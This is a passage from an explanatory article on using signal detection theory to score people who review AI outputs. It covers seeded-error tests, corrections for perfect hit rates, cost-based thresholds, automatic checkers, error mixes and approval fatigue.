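Miller checked the approximation by calculating the exact distribution of d′. The approximation gave quite accurate confidence intervals with more than 50 to 100 items of each kind and a d′ of up to 2.5. With fewer items, it can underestimate the standard error. For a d′ of 2 and 32 items of each kind, it gives 0.38 when the correct value is about 0.42. The 40 seeded errors here are slightly too few to trust the formula fully.

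Reviewers should also receive equal numbers of items. In 5,000 simulated experiments, Miller compared people tested on 20 items of each kind with people tested on 80 of each, all with a true d′ of 2.56. The group with fewer items appeared significantly better in 8.8 percent of the experiments, although chance alone should have produced this in 2.5 percent.

### The reviewer who approves everything

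A third reviewer approves all 200 outputs without reading them. The record shows no ability to tell good outputs from bad, so d′ should be 0. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 0, so the formula needs a correction. Adding 0.5 to the counts and 1 to the totals gives a hit rate of 0.5/41, or 1.2 percent, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/161, or 0.3 percent. The resulting d′ is 0.49.

That score is not far below the 0.62 for the programmers who judged AI-written assertions, yet it comes entirely from the unequal numbers of items. Zero rejections out of 160 is stronger evidence of a low rate than zero out of 40, so the correction leaves the false-alarm rate lower than the hit rate. By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who rejects everything would get a d′ of −0.49.

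Scaling the correction to the share of errors in the test removes the problem. Here that share is 20 percent, so the analyst adds 0.2 to the hits and 0.4 to the number of seeded errors, and adds 0.8 to the false alarms and 1.6 to the number of clean outputs. The hit and false-alarm rates are then both 0.5 percent (0.2/40.4 and 0.8/161.6), so d′ is 0. The total added is the same as before, but it is split in proportion to the number of outputs of each kind. For P and Q, this correction lowers d′ by only about 0.03.

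The scaled correction has a drawback when a reviewer catches every error. With 40 hits out of 40 and 16 false alarms, the standard correction gives a d′ of 3.5 and the scaled one gives 3.8, because adding only 0.2 leaves the hit rate closer to 1. Brown and White calculated the effects of many corrections and recommended adding a constant between 0.25 and 0.5 to every count, so 0.2 is slightly below their range. When the choice of correction changes d′ this much, the firm should report the raw counts and treat d′ as unknown.

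Confidence ratings also help here, and Hautus recommends them because an analyst can merge neighbouring ratings until no rate is exactly 0 or 1. They don't help when a reviewer gives every output the same rating. In that case, c is more informative than d′. With the standard correction, the reviewer who approves everything has a c of 2.5.

### Setting the target threshold

Whether P or Q has the better threshold depends on how common errors are in ordinary work and how much harm a miss does. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary outputs contain an error, and both reviewers keep the hit and false-alarm rates they had in the test.

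| In 1,000 outputs, 50 with errors | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 15 | 5 |
| Good outputs rejected | 95 | 380 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 false alarms | 245 | 430 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 40 false alarms | 695 | 580 |

With 19 good outputs for each bad one, the best beta is 19 divided by the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. P's beta of 1.98 is right if a miss is about 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and Q's beta of 0.45 is right if it is about 42 times as bad. P's errors do less total harm than Q's as long as a miss is less than 28.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

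Managers rarely have such a ratio, but they can estimate one by asking how many good outputs they would let a reviewer reject to catch one more error. The answer may show that review isn't worthwhile. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, accepting everything would do as much harm as 500 false alarms. Q's work reduces that harm by the equivalent of only 70 false alarms, before counting what the firm pays for Q's time.

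Reviewers increasingly work with an automatic checker that marks suspicious outputs. They then need two thresholds, one for marked outputs and one for the rest. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person should be more willing to report a signal when the automatic system has raised an alert, and less willing when it has not.

Suppose the checker flags 80 percent of the 50 erroneous outputs and 10 percent of the 950 good ones. It then flags 40 errors and 95 good outputs, leaving 10 errors and 855 good outputs unflagged. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and the reviewer judges independently of the checker, the best beta is about 0.24 for flagged outputs and 8.6 for unflagged ones. P's single beta of 1.98 would be much too strict for flagged outputs and much too lax for the rest. A firm that uses a checker should therefore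 score reviewers separately on flagged and unflagged outputs.

### More errors in the test than in the job

The test contained 20 percent errors and the job contains 5 percent. People usually become more reluctant to reject when errors are rarer, so P may have a higher threshold at work than in the test. If P responded fully to the difference, c would rise by 0.86. The next table uses the fractions of that rise that Embrey's students showed with and without feedback.

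| Share of the ideal adjustment | P's c at work | P's hit rate at work | Share of all outputs P rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 70% | 13% |
| 21% | 0.56 | 63% | 10% |
| 55% | 0.85 | 52% | 6% |
| All | 1.24 | 37% | 3% |

The last column gives firms an easy way to check whether P applies the same threshold at work as in the test. They can record how often P rejects outputs in ordinary work, without knowing which rejections are right. If the rate is close to 13 percent, the threshold is probably the same. If it is near 3 percent, P is catching far fewer errors at work than in the test. This check assumes that P's d′ is the same in both settings and that the firm has a fair estimate of the real error rate, which it can get by having experts check a random sample.

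Another solution is to seed ordinary work at a low rate. One seeded error per 100 outputs would raise the error rate from 5 to about 6 percent, which should lower P's best c by only 0.1. This is slow, since a reviewer would have to check 4,000 outputs to meet 40 seeded errors. A special test with 100 errors and 100 clean outputs would be much quicker and would reduce the standard errors for P and Q to about 0.22 and 0.21, but it would be an even worse guide to their everyday thresholds. It is probably best to use the special test to measure d′, and sparse seeding or the rejection rate to measure c.

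### Errors that are easier than the real ones

People who invent seeded errors may produce obvious ones. Errors taken from a log of real mistakes are more realistic, but the log contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. Reviewers' hit rate on logged errors is therefore likely to be higher than on mistakes that nobody has found yet.

Scoring each type of error separately reduces this problem. Beck's workers caught 82 percent of the easy errors and 31 percent of those that required understanding the reporting rules, so they would catch 56.5 percent in a test with equal numbers of each. If only a fifth of the real errors were easy, their expected hit rate at work would be 41 percent. Firms can reweight the results this way whenever they know the rough mix of error types in practice, and an occasional re-check of accepted outputs will reveal types that the test left out.

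The mix of errors also changes when the AI improves. Suppose Beck's workers had a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and a new version of the AI stopped making the easy errors. Although the workers would be treating every output exactly as before, their d′ would fall from 1.45 to 0.79, and their c would rise from 0.56 to 0.89 because the midpoint between the two curves would move.

A d′ therefore describes a reviewer working on a particular kind of material. Two people's scores can be compared fairly if they reviewed the same outputs, but this year's score can't be compared fairly with last year's if the AI has changed in between. Reusing some of the test items can separate changes in the reviewer from changes in the errors, provided the reviewer doesn't remember those items. Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for example after a system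 update or staff change.

### Several errors, and reviewers who edit

Real outputs often contain more than one error. If a reviewer has a 50 percent chance of noticing each error, they have a 50 percent chance of rejecting an output with one error and an 88 percent chance of rejecting an output with three. The reviewer would seem more sensitive on the second output despite being no better at spotting errors. Seeding one error per output keeps the scores comparable. For ordinary work, the firm can divide outputs into smaller units and count each separately.

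Errors also differ in severity. The firm can use one false-alarm rate for the whole test, but it should calculate a separate hit rate for each level of severity and set the target threshold according to how much harm a missed error at each level would do. A reviewer who misses ten awkward phrases but catches every wrong dosage may be doing what the firm wants.

Many reviewers correct outputs instead of rejecting them. An edit can count as a rejection if it changes the passage that contains the seeded error, or if it changes the meaning of a clean output. Purely stylistic edits count as acceptance. The correction itself needs a separate score, because people can notice a problem and fail to solve it, as happened four times in the study of silent defects in an agent's code. Counting the clean outputs that edits made worse will show whether the reviewer is adding errors.

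The size of an edit cannot replace a confidence rating. A reviewer may change a single digit they are certain is wrong, or rewrite a whole paragraph because of a vague doubt.

### When experts disagree about what is wrong

Signal detection theory requires a right answer for each output, but some outputs have no answer that everyone accepts, most clearly when the question is whether an output is fair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker write that anyone who applies the theory to unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness, and that the many definitions of fairness cannot all hold at the same time.

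A reviewer's score therefore depends on the chosen standard. Suppose the firm counts an AI's hiring recommendations as fair when the AI recommends equal shares of men and women. A reviewer who checks only whether equally qualified people are treated the same will produce misses and false alarms, and the low d′ would reflect a disagreement about fairness. The inspector who rejected hooks for harmless blemishes also scored badly because of a rule, not poor eyesight.

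For less contested material, two experts can label the outputs independently before the test. Leaving out the cases they disagree on gives a cleaner score but makes the test easier than the job. Alternatively, the firm can score each reviewer twice, once against each expert's labels. If d′ is high with one set and low with the other, the firm needs to agree on a standard before it judges the reviewer.

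### Matching the remedy to the score

A reviewer with a low d′ needs training, more time or clearer evidence to discriminate better. A reviewer with a misplaced threshold needs different payoffs, or information about how common errors are and how they have done so far. P and Q differ mainly in their thresholds, so they need to agree on how serious a missed error is, and a course on spotting errors would be a poor first step for either of them.

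Experiments on discrimination between groups of people support this division. In the *reducing discrimination* experiments, changing evaluators' time or their motivation to process relevant information affected the noise in their judgments but not their bias towards a group. Asking them not to favour a certain group reduced bias without affecting noise. Combining that request with a requirement to take more time affected both. Bias towards a group is not the same as c, but the results show that an instruction and extra time can affect different parts of a judgment.

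The division is not perfect. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Telling people how accurate the AI was led to a similar reliance loss and a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap that explained the AI's prediction, even though it might seem likely to change only how often they followed the AI. In another study they reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Firms should therefore measure d′ and c again after any change.

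| Pattern in the scores | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Low d′ on every type of error | Training, more time, better tools for checking evidence |
| Low d′ on one type of error | Instruction in the relevant rule, or a specialist for that type |
| Acceptable d′, c above the target | A higher reward for catching errors, less work for each rejection, feedback on misses |
| Acceptable d′, c below the target | Feedback on false alarms, information about the real error rate |
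| Misses even on unmistakable errors | Fewer outputs per person, breaks, a fixed procedure for checking each part |

The last pattern may become common among people who supervise AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving requests for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. They recommend training people to recognise fatigue, rotating them between jobs and adding pauses to the interface. This is a position paper, so a firm that adopts these measures should test them by including a few obvious errors among the requests.

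If a firm tells reviewers about every seeded error they missed, they will learn how they are doing, which they seldom can from ordinary work. But they may also conclude that errors are more common than they are. The firm can prevent this by telling them the real error rate and how many errors it has added.
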